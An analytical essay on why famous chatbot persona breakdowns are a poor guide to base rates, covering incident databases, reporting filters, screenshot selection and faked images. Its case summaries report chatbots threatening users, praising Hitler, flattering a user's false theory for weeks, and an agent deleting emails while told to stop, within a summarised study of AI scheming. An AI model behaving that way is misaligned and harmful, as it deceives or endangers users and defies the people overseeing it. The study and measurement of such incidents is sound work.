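# Selection effects in the public record of chatbot persona breakdowns

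## What counts as a persona breakdown, and how one becomes publicly known

A chatbot's persona is the stable manner, values and self-description that its developer intends it to show. Most developers aim for something like a friendly, mild-mannered assistant. Now and then a chatbot departs strikingly from that character, somebody publishes the exchange, and the episode becomes famous. The public knows a few dozen such episodes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 850 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in December 2025. Even at one conversation per user per week, that makes more than three billion conversations a month. Nobody picked the famous cases at random, so what they show about how reliably developers control a persona in normal use depends heavily on how they came to light.

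### Setting a persona, and breaking it

A developer has two main tools for shaping a chatbot's persona, training and hidden instructions. As Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains, a language model starts out as a base model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. It has no default personality and will imitate whatever author or character the text suggests. Training narrows that range. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a base model on sample conversations written by people, hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies, and used the rankings to push the model towards the preferred manner. The developer then places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. From January 2023, ChatGPT's opened with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Neither tool fixes the character permanently, because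 the model still predicts its next words from the whole conversation so far.

A persona breakdown is an episode in which a deployed chatbot plainly departs from its intended persona. In February 2024, for example, users found a prompt that addressed Microsoft's Copilot as "SupremacyAGI", a character Microsoft had not designed. Copilot replied with demands for worship and threats to torture users.

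Persona breakdowns are easily confused with factual errors and with harmful answers given in the normal persona, but how bad an answer is does not determine whether it is out of character. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a legal drafting tool that fabricates authority which then ends up in a court filing. The tool may have been courteous throughout. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) mentions a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. That advice could easily do more damage than a rant about worship, yet a chatbot can give it while staying in the role of helpful adviser.

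The definition depends heavily on the word "plainly", which is hard to apply in some cases. In May 2025 a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks began a conversation about mathematics with ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o. Over several weeks the chatbot assured him that his homemade theory could break all known encryption and make him a millionaire. Understanding AI connects cases like his with persona drift, a gradual movement away from the intended persona over a conversation. Each flattering reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next reply, which makes further flattery more likely. The article concedes that it is hard to be sure drift explains what happened to Brooks. No single message marks the break, so reasonable people could put it in different places.

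An exchange can become widely known without clearly being a persona breakdown. In March 2026, a screenshot spread on X of Anthropic's chatbot Claude answering a request for its "darkest secret" by saying that training kills off less compliant versions of itself. According to NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me*, no major news organisation had independently verified the screenshot. Even if it is genuine, it is debatable whether a gloomy answer to a request for a dark secret is out of character.

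### Exposure, base rate and reporting probability

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the features of a case affect whether anyone observes it. If people post chatbots' insults but not their dull lapses, a collection of posts will make it seem that most lapses are insults.

Three quantities need to be distinguished because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count of incidents mixes them. Exposure is the amount of use in which a breakdown could have occurred, usually counted in conversations. The base rate is the share of conversations of a stated kind in which a breakdown occurs. The reporting probability is the chance that a breakdown enters the public record, which consists of posts, news reports, court filings, company statements, and incident databases (public catalogues of AI failures).

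Their case study concerns harmful answers rather than personas, but it shows how much the three can diverge. They estimate the exposure at about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025 in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also estimate that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore rose by two thirds, while the base rate fell from 60% to about a third. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, contained one distinct individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. Someone using only that database would see cases triple and could not tell that the rate per conversation had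 fallen.

The estimates are rough because they extend figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The comparison is also uneven, since the database includes only cases that ended in physical harm, a much higher threshold than a bad reply. But the estimate is about a million times the recorded number, so a large gap would remain even if the estimate were off by a considerable amount.

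Ordinary use means conversations by people who are not trying to make the chatbot misbehave, in the proportions in which those conversations occur. In autumn 2026 a joke spread on TikTok in which people told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app, then posted its sentimental farewell. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports more than 14 million views for a single repost. Hardly anyone in the trend meant harm, but the proportions matter too, and these posts don't show how often ChatGPT turns sentimental with people who want help with something like a spreadsheet.

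### Six filters between an episode and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An invented case illustrates each filter.

Suppose Marta, a teacher in Porto, asks a popular chatbot in Portuguese to scale up a cake recipe for thirty pupils. Halfway through the conversation, the chatbot says that its name is the Warden, that Marta is wasting its time, and that she must ask permission before her next question. One message later, it returns to the recipe.

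The first step is detection. The harm has to occur, and somebody has to be in a position to notice it. Marta notices the Warden because it is hard to miss. If the replies had only grown a little colder over forty messages, she might have noticed nothing.

Next comes attribution, which requires someone to recognise the episode as a failure of the AI system. Marta may think she has set off a joke mode, or wonder what she typed wrong. Companies and users also disagree about attribution. Microsoft blamed manipulated prompts for Copilot's disturbing replies in early 2024, while users reported such replies in standard use as well, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024). The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the users' side. Where the company's account prevails, the episode is recorded as someone tricking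 the chatbot.

The breakdown must also be recorded, and the record must survive. Marta wants her recipe, so she scrolls on, and a week later she clears her chat history. She could have taken a screenshot in two seconds, but only if she had thought of it before then.

Even if the user took a screenshot, the breakdown becomes publicly known only if the screenshot reaches someone who reports it. If she just shows it to a colleague or sends it to the developer, the public doesn't learn of it. The law would not change this, because a rude reply about cake is far too minor to trigger a reporting requirement. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act makes companies report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but doesn't give the authorities a mandate to share those reports publicly. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security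 breaches and loss-of-control events at a handful of developers.

Or she may post the screenshot on social media. The Warden is then in the public record in the wide sense, even if only eleven people see the post. Whether anyone who compiles cases will find it depends on the last two filters.

The two best-known databases collect incidents differently. The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles, which a language model then sorts, so a post that no journalist picks up never reaches it. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about incidents that they come across. On the database's leaderboard, lead editor Daniel Atherton has 902 new incidents, and the next named person has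 93. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a small group of people happens to read. Marta's post would also make a weak source by itself. Atherton and McGregor will accept a firsthand post when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it, but they advise against screenshots whose origin nobody can trace.

Suppose a Lisbon newspaper runs the story and someone submits it to the AI Incident Database. The Warden would still be out of scope, because the database collects alleged harms and near harms. Under its guide, a false or offensive chatbot reply does not qualify on that ground alone. Editors look for something further, such as psychological injury, repeated harmful interaction, or a person who relied on the answer, and Marta was only cross for an evening. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of harm, but the database was never meant to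 count persona breakdowns and includes one only because of the damage it did. The OECD entry on Copilot was likewise included because of the psychological harm to users, not because the chatbot's persona changed.

Small differences at each filter compound quickly. Suppose two kinds of breakdown happen equally often. If half the cases of the first kind passed each of the six filters, one in 64 would reach the database. More than half of the second kind would reach it if nine in ten passed each filter, making that kind more than thirty times as visible. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

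### Which incidents get through

Mengesha and colleagues sort incidents into three tiers by probability of inclusion. Incidents in the high-probability tier are acute, dramatic, novel and clearly about AI, and they affect individual consumers who are vocal, well-resourced and English-speaking. One of the paper's two examples closely matches the famous persona breakdowns: an American chatbot produces a shocking output, the output goes viral, and the company issues a statement.

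The middle tier contains incidents that people detect and record but that are hard to attribute or disclose, such as algorithmic bias that comes out through litigation or academic surveys. The bottom tier contains slow, subtle and diffuse harms, especially to remote or marginalised people, that no institution records. The example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

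The tiers are informed judgements, because measuring inclusion would require a full list of incidents to compare the databases against. Other people who work with these databases have reached much the same view. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event for anyone to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Atherton and McGregor make similar points about their own archive. They are all reasoning from how the databases gather material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, though the reasoning seems sound.

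On this account, persona drift looks unlikely to become public, because it is slow and private and the user may be enjoying it. Brooks's case became public because the *New York Times* profiled him, after he had stayed up late for weeks and tried to warn computer scientists about his discovery.

The chance that an incident gets reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, observes that more incidents get reported when AI has the public's attention, and that individual incidents may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A strange reply that made headlines in 2023 might not be covered now.

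### The best-known cases

For some chatbots, several of the filters hardly existed. Microsoft's Tay answered people publicly on Twitter, so detection, recording and disclosure happened as soon as it posted. Ingram (2016) reported on its racist messages the morning after they began, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* lists 28 reports about an episode that lasted less than a day. The Grok account on X was just as public in July 2025. Understanding AI notes that the version on xAI's own website did not go through the same change, perhaps because it was not receiving a live feed of other users' reactions.

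Private conversations became public only when someone shared them. Sometimes a journalist did this, and sometimes a user shared a screenshot, as in August 2025, when Google's Gemini got stuck on a programming problem and called itself a fool in its working notes. Antena 3's *Cele patru momente când inteligența artificială a scăpat de sub control* retells that episode from *Time* magazine. The developer was not the first to speak publicly in any of the cases below.

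| Date | Product | What happened | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay (Microsoft) | Racist and antisemitic messages | Public posts on Twitter |
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | Urged a columnist to leave his wife | The columnist's account in the *New York Times* |
| February 2024 | Copilot (Microsoft) | "SupremacyAGI" demanded worship | A prompt found by a Reddit user, then users' posts |
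| November 2024 | Gemini (Google) | A reply told a student to die | The student and his sister spoke to CBS News |
| May 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Endorsed a user's false mathematics for weeks | *New York Times* profile of the user |
| July 2025 | Grok on X (xAI) | Praised Hitler, took the name "MechaHitler" | Public posts on X |
| August 2025 | Gemini (Google) | Extreme self-criticism during a coding task | A user's screenshot |

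## What a count of known breakdowns can show

The table above lists seven cases from a little over nine years, which is few for products with hundreds of millions of users. Seven known cases could come from a few hundred breakdowns or from many millions, depending on how often a breakdown becomes known, so the short list does not show that breakdowns are rare.

### Known cases, conversations and rates

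The relationship is simple enough to write down:

K = N × p × r

K is the number of known cases, N is the exposure counted in conversations, p is the base rate, and r is the reporting probability. N times p is the number of breakdowns that happened, and r is the share of those that became known. The formula predicts the average value of K, and the actual count will scatter around it.

Consider an invented chatbot that has held one billion conversations and has ten known breakdowns. The product p × r must then be ten in a billion, or 1 in 100 million. The count fixes nothing else, and many pairs of values have that product:

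| Share of breakdowns that becomes known (r) | Breakdowns that happened | Base rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 1 in 100 |

Ten known breakdowns could come from a chatbot that breaks down once in a million conversations or from one that breaks down once in 100. The first would be extremely dependable, while someone who starts five conversations a day with the second would run into a breakdown about every three weeks.

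Another difficulty is that r is an average over all the breakdowns that happened. Suppose the chatbot insulted 1,000 people and 1% of the insults became known. Suppose it also turned vague and sulky in a million other conversations that nobody posted. The public would know of ten breakdowns, all insults, and would know of the same ten if the sulky conversations had never happened. A count is therefore informative mainly about the kinds of breakdown that people bother to publish.

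The count itself, K, can also be wrong. Faked screenshots inflate it, and so does counting one episode twice, which is a real problem in the databases.

### Why a single known case proves little

People sometimes treat a famous breakdown as proof that a developer can't control its product. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little the mere existence of a case can prove. In its simplest form:

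odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the product is unreliable ÷ chance of the evidence if it is reliable)

Two hypothetical products each have a billion conversations. The reliable one breaks down once in a million conversations and the unreliable one once in a hundred. One breakdown in 100 becomes known for both products. The formula predicts ten known cases for the reliable product and 100,000 for the unreliable one.

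Suppose somebody learns only that at least one breakdown is known. If cases become known independently of each other, the chance of this is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995%, for the reliable product, which averages ten known cases. For the unreliable product it is almost exactly 100%. The ratio of the second chance to the first is 1.00005, so a person who started at even odds should raise their probability that the product is the unreliable one from 50% to about 50.001%. Knowing that at least one breakdown occurred therefore hardly helps to tell the products apart, even though one breaks down ten thousand times as often as the other.

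This depends on scale. If each product had held only 10,000 conversations, the reliable one would average 0.0001 known cases and the unreliable one would average one. A known breakdown would then be over 6,000 times as likely from the unreliable product, so it would be sensible to take it seriously. A known breakdown can also be informative for a large product if breakdowns hardly ever become known. With a billion conversations and a reporting probability of 1 in a million, the reliable product would average only 0.001 known cases, so even one would be strong evidence against a product's reliability. Famous cases can therefore prove something, but they prove little when a good product with that much use would have produced some anyway.

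The public usually knows roughly how many cases there are, and that number is very informative if r is known. If one breakdown in 100 became known, the unreliable product would average far more than ten known cases. If only one in a million did, it would average ten, the same as the reliable product with the higher reporting probability. Each of these two combinations has a 12.5% chance of producing exactly ten known cases, and they are equally likely to produce any other number. No count of known cases can therefore favour one of these two explanations over the other. Telling them apart requires information about r or another way of measuring p.

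### What range of rates a count allows

Even without knowing r, researchers can work out which base rates the count rules out. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for finding the range of values consistent with the data when the observed cases are not a random selection. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists his bounds among the tools that researchers could apply to AI incident databases. The approach starts with no assumptions about the unseen cases, then adds assumptions one at a time so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range.

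For the invented chatbot with ten known breakdowns, the other 999,999,990 conversations might have included no breakdowns or been nothing but breakdowns. The base rate therefore lies somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 100%. The lower limit is firm as long as the ten cases are genuine and distinct. The upper limit is useless, but the count alone doesn't support a tighter one.

If everyone agrees that at most one breakdown in ten becomes known, the lower limit rises to 1 in 10 million. If they also agree that at least one in 100,000 becomes known, the upper limit drops to 1 in 1,000. The upper limit is still 10,000 times the lower one, which is the ratio between the two guesses about r. Waiting for more data wouldn't narrow the range, because another billion conversations with another ten known cases would give the same limits.

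Someone who read only 3,000 random conversations and found no breakdown could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. This is the same upper limit as the one derived from a billion conversations and two contestable assumptions.

Mengesha and colleagues similarly treat the count in an incident database as a minimum for the true number of harms, and use other sources to estimate the number itself. Where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate. By that standard, nobody should estimate a base rate for the invented chatbot.

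### How two databases arrive at their totals

Many of the counts that people quote about AI failures come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, and the OECD's monitor, which sorts news automatically. Both methods affect the totals.

Editors of the AI Incident Database review each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Most submitters had submitted only one report, and the most prolific were current or former editors. Developers seldom confirm or correct the entries. The editors had tagged a public response for only 48 of the 962 incidents.

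By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the database had grown by about half in little more than a year, to 1,460 incidents. The total could have risen because AI systems failed more often, people used them more, journalists wrote more about them, or a few volunteers had more free time.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's articles come from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into clusters about the same event. Besides incidents, the monitor lists hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. At the time of Mengesha and colleagues' paper, it contained 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. The two databases define an incident in nearly the same way, so most of the gap probably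 comes from how they collect and group articles.

The monitor groups articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window. If the articles appear further apart than that, it may record them as separate events. For example, if a Lisbon newspaper ran the story of Marta, whose recipe assistant briefly became the Warden, on a Monday and a columnist returned to it nine days later, the monitor might count two incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or even years after it, as analysis and trend pieces replace the first reports. A famous persona breakdown that journalists keep retelling could therefore turn into several entries, while an obscure one gets a single entry or none. The monitor also picks up articles about a general pattern rather than one event, which the researchers call composite narratives.

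Comparing the two AI databases to estimate how many cases both miss would give too low a number. Epidemiologists make such estimates from overlapping lists of patients, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 50 cases, another has 40, and ten cases appear on both. The first list contains a quarter of the cases on the second, so it presumably contains about a quarter of all cases, which makes the total about 200. This only works if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Both AI databases depend heavily on news articles, so a case in one is much more likely to be in the other, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. A breakdown that no journalist covers is probably missing from both, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

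### The self-harm conversations

Mengesha and colleagues' case study of conversations about suicide and self-harm concerns harmful answers, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of persona breakdowns. But it shows in detail how much a count can miss, and how much the count depends on what is considered a case.

The table shows the matching entries the researchers found in both databases alongside their estimates of failed conversations, in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or didn't discourage it.

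| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over 5,000-fold |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| OECD monitor: distinct individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated failed conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
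| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

Of the twelve entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, only six described individual people, while three reported safety tests and three were composite narratives. Two of the composites account for the enormous rise in instances of harm. One covered OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered a review of chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote various harms. Removing composites and duplicates reduced the OECD monitor's 77 entries to three cases. Depending on what is counted, the two databases can support claims of anything from a threefold to a five-thousandfold increase.

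The estimates of what really happened come from multiplying several figures. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were American. Its share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Dividing the number of American ChatGPT users by that share gives about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. The researchers multiplied these numbers by OpenAI's published estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to get the 4 and 12 million conversations. For the failures, they took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's assessments of successive models, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

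A constant error in the number of users would not affect the falling failure rate. The researchers calculated failures by multiplying conversations by OpenAI's share of bad replies, so dividing failures by conversations gives back OpenAI's assessment of its own models, averaged over the months. The fall from 60% to a third is therefore not independent confirmation that chatbots improved. If OpenAI graded its later models more leniently, the real improvement was smaller.

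OpenAI also graded its models on conversations it described as challenging, but the researchers applied the results to every conversation on the subject. Chatbots presumably do better in easier conversations. If the true share of bad replies was only a tenth as large in both years, there would have been 240,000 failed conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be unchanged, and each estimate would still be more than 100,000 times the number of distinct cases in the OECD monitor.

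The trend is more sensitive to the assumption that ChatGPT's competitors improved along with it. If they had still given bad replies 60% of the time throughout 2025, the overall rate for that year would have been a little above 40% instead of a third, according to a rough recalculation with the researchers' figures. The rate would still have fallen, but by less.

Mengesha and colleagues tested the result with a simulation in which each failure estimate could be off by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by about 1.5. It gave a 59% chance that exposure rose while the rate fell, a 10% chance that the rate rose, and a 32% chance that the trend couldn't be classified. This is modest support for the result. The simulation probably exaggerates the doubt that comes from errors in the number of users, because it varied the four estimates independently, whereas such an error would affect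 both the exposure estimates and the failure estimates that contain them. The rate probably fell, if OpenAI's grading can be trusted.

### When a rising count means a rising rate

Perhaps one can avoid the problem of unknown reporting by looking at changes over time. If a database always misses 99% of cases, its count will still double when the number of cases doubles. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for trends, with the condition that the method of measurement stays fixed. Dividing the formula for a later period by the formula for an earlier one shows what the argument requires:

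K₂/K₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (r₂/r₁)

Readers can infer the change in the base rate from a change in the count of known breakdowns only if they know how much exposure changed and have reason to think the reporting probability stayed the same.

In the self-harm figures, for example, the OECD's distinct cases tripled, the number of conversations tripled, and the estimated rate fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. For the equation to balance, r must have risen by a factor of 1.8, since 3 = 3 × 0.55 × 1.8. Here r includes the chance that a bad reply was followed by physical harm, because the database only lists conversations that were. A reader who corrected for exposure but assumed constant reporting would conclude that the rate had stayed level, although the estimated rate fell by almost half. The increase in cases could also be due to chance, because there were only four in total. If the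 expected number had been the same in both years, at least three of the four would still fall in 2025 about 31% of the time.

There are good reasons to doubt that reporting is stable. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for detecting the incidents that the monitor featured before November 2024. Comparing 2024 with 2025 therefore mixes the two methods, unless the OECD also ran the older articles through the new one. Another OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, divides reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which removes the effect of general growth in AI news. But a theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises, if another theme is growing faster.

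*Underwriting the Agent Economy* accounts for exposure by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use. The incident index combines four measures: entries on generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic about matters such as content moderation and banned accounts. The usage index includes numbers of users, messages and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

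The researchers recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two measures each time, and it fell in 44 of them, so no single source drives the result. However, this test can't detect a change in reporting that affects several sources together. If the true rate of failure had stayed constant, a drop in r to a fifth of its earlier level would produce the same curve. That is a large drop, but the researchers suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of public attention in the AI Incident Database. When they compared that database alone with business spending on AI models, the ratio fell by 91%, because entries roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025, but these actions depend on how hard OpenAI looks for violations, and many of them concern misbehaviour by users. The researchers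 call their incident index a very noisy signal and claim only that use is growing much faster than incidents. It would be a stretch to infer from this that chatbots stay in character more reliably.

### A fivefold rise on X

A rising count is harder to dismiss if the people compiling it also measured public attention. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs tried to do this in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), using posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and they also counted related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Most of their examples involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing code or managing email. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop.

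These are mostly not persona breakdowns. The researchers instructed their scoring model to discount conversations in which the user had role-played with a chatbot about sentience or "breaking free", or had deliberately tried to make it misbehave, so several famous persona breakdowns would probably have scored close to zero. But the researchers faced the same problem as anyone who counts persona breakdowns from screenshots, and they documented their method unusually well.

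The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used words associated with scheming or shock, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model then discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline, which left 183,420. These are posts that passed a deliberately lenient filter, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A post with no transcript was supposed to score zero. Only 895 posts scored at least 5, the threshold for inclusion, and merging reports of the same event reduced these to 698 incidents.

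Small changes in scoring could greatly change the total. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter model would have removed most of them. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests its general judgement is sound, but 52 posts are far too few to detect a low rate of false acceptances. If Claude wrongly accepted just one in 1,000 of the posts it should have rejected, about 180 of the 895 reports would be false.

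False reports distort the trend less, because they should increase roughly in line with the number of posts. The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the lenient filter rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents made up 0.2% of the filtered posts at the beginning and 0.6% at the end. The statistical tests practically rule out a random fluctuation.

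Comparing the growth in incidents with the growth in posts about scheming is meant to account for attention, because the count can rise when more people look for a behaviour and post about it. If more discussion were the only cause, incidents and posts should grow at a similar pace. Incidents grew 4.9-fold and posts 1.7-fold, which leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that general discussion doesn't explain.

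That rules out the simplest version of the attention effect, but the volume of discussion is a poor measure of the reporting probability. r depends on whether a user whose agent misbehaves posts a screenshot with enough context to score 5. More than 99% of the filtered posts didn't meet that standard. They include vague complaints, commentary and ordinary mistakes, and there is no particular reason to expect their number to track the habits of the few people who publish good evidence. Programmers might learn over a few months which kinds of behaviour interest others and start to attach full transcripts. The count of incidents would then rise sharply with hardly any increase in discussion and no change in the agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their finding could reflect more reporting of high-quality evidence.

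Removing duplicates doesn't solve this either. Posts about the deleted emails made up 112 of the 895, and the researchers correctly counted them as one incident. But a story that spreads so widely also prompts other people to post similar experiences they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Those are separate, genuine incidents, so they stay in the count after duplicates are merged.

The lack of data on exposure, meaning how much people used agents, is a still larger gap. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, came out during the five months, as did several new models suited to such work, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Nobody knows how much more the people in the sample were using agents by March. If their use roughly tripled, that would account for the remaining 2.9-fold rise without any change in the number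 of incidents per use.

In discussing their study's limitations, Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They list wider deployment, heavier use and changed reporting as possible explanations, and say their method can't reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme. They lack what they call denominator data, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed and did not. They also note that X over-represents technology professionals, that confidentiality prevents many developers from sharing transcripts, and that the true frequency is almost certainly higher than their figures suggest. They maintain, however, that the data can indicate whether such behaviour is becoming more common overall. This claim is more modest because it concerns N × p rather than p, so it doesn't require a figure for exposure. It still requires stable reporting, which the comparison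 with posts doesn't establish.

The same data may allow a better comparison. The scoring model recorded whether each post included a transcript and whether the problem was a mundane error, so the researchers could count, month by month, the posts that document mundane errors by agents with a full transcript. These posts take the same effort to publish as the incident reports and come from much the same people using the same products. If they also rose about fivefold, heavier use and changed posting habits would explain most of the increase in incidents. If they rose only 1.7-fold, the case that the agents' behaviour had changed would be much stronger, although mundane errors might also have become rarer as models improved.

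## Screenshots: what they leave out, which are faked and which spread

Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to give a post no credit unless it included a transcript. People on X don't require one, and many know a famous persona breakdown only from a cropped image of one reply.

### What the picture leaves out

Suppose Marta, the teacher from Porto, had posted a screenshot showing only the message in which her recipe assistant called itself the Warden. Most readers would conclude that the chatbot becomes hostile when people ask about cake. Several things not shown in the screenshot could change that conclusion.

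The most important thing a screenshot leaves out is the earlier turns, because they shape every later reply. If Marta had asked for a prison drama ten messages earlier, the chatbot would have been playing the Warden at her request. Copilot's threats as "SupremacyAGI" also look spontaneous in a screenshot that crops out the prompt.

Custom instructions are requests that a user types into the settings once and the app adds to every conversation. They don't appear in the chat window. A user whose settings say "talk to me like a prison guard" could post screenshots of the whole conversation and still mislead readers, because the screenshots wouldn't show that instruction.

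Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations and use them in later ones, which can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If Marta's son had played a prison game on her account the week before, those notes might bring the Warden back, and her surprise would be sincere. This would still be a fault, since the game has no place in a cake recipe. But the screenshot would then be evidence of poor use of memory on an account with an unusual history, and little evidence about accounts without one.

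The model version is usually missing too. Developers replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the free and paid versions may run different models. An undated screenshot therefore can't show that the current product would behave the same way. For the same reason, getting a polite answer to the same prompt a month later doesn't show that the screenshot is fake.

Finally, most chat apps let users ask for another answer to the same message. A screenshot shows only the answer the user kept.

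Even a genuine screenshot shared with its full context can mislead people about the cause of what it shows. In February 2026, Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began to talk about its mother, and customers shared examples on Reddit. The remarks looked like a typical persona breakdown. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Woolworths said they probably came from its staff's attempt to make Olive more personable, and that the company removed that part of the script. If so, Olive was following the poorly conceived persona it had been given.

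### Two hundred tries

Discarded attempts deserve some arithmetic, because they can make a rare reply look typical. Suppose a chatbot gives a bizarre answer to a certain question once in 200 tries. Someone who asks once has a 0.5% chance of seeing it. If 200 people each ask once, the chance that at least one of them sees it is

1 − (199/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a prompt has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a bizarre answer, and 200 people each try it once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get such an answer. The person who gets it posts a screenshot, while those who got dull answers have nothing to post, so the public sees one picture and no sign of the other 199 attempts. A single user who retries the prompt until they have made 200 attempts has the same 63% chance.

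A screenshot can still be a selected result when the poster truthfully adds "this was my first try". That rules out the user who kept pressing retry, but in the group of 200 everybody was on their first try. The selection happened between people, and the poster may not know that anyone else asked.

More attempts also make the posted answer more extreme. If people post only the strangest of 200 answers, the public will typically see answers from the strangest half a percent of what the chatbot produces. If 20,000 people copy a joke prompt, about 100 of the answers will be that strange, and the one that becomes famous will probably be the worst of those.

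A screenshot shows, at best, that a chatbot can give a particular answer. Working out how often it does so requires the number of attempts, which the poster usually doesn't know.

### McDonald's and Chipotle

All of this assumes that the chatbot wrote the words in the screenshot. Screenshots are easy to fake, since anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before capturing the screen.

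In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that the McDonald's customer service assistant would debug Python code for anyone who asked. One told readers to stop paying $20 a month for Claude. Fast Company reports that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. Grok's summary described users testing the assistant with various programming questions and cited 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the images were believed to be fraudulent.

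An anonymous account of an investigation nobody else has seen is weak evidence that the screenshot was faked. The repeated use of one image is stronger evidence, because the claim was easy to test. If the McDonald's assistant had written code for the public, some of the many people who saw the posts would surely have tried it and published their own screenshots. McDonald's could have fixed the assistant before they tried, but a fake is the likelier explanation.

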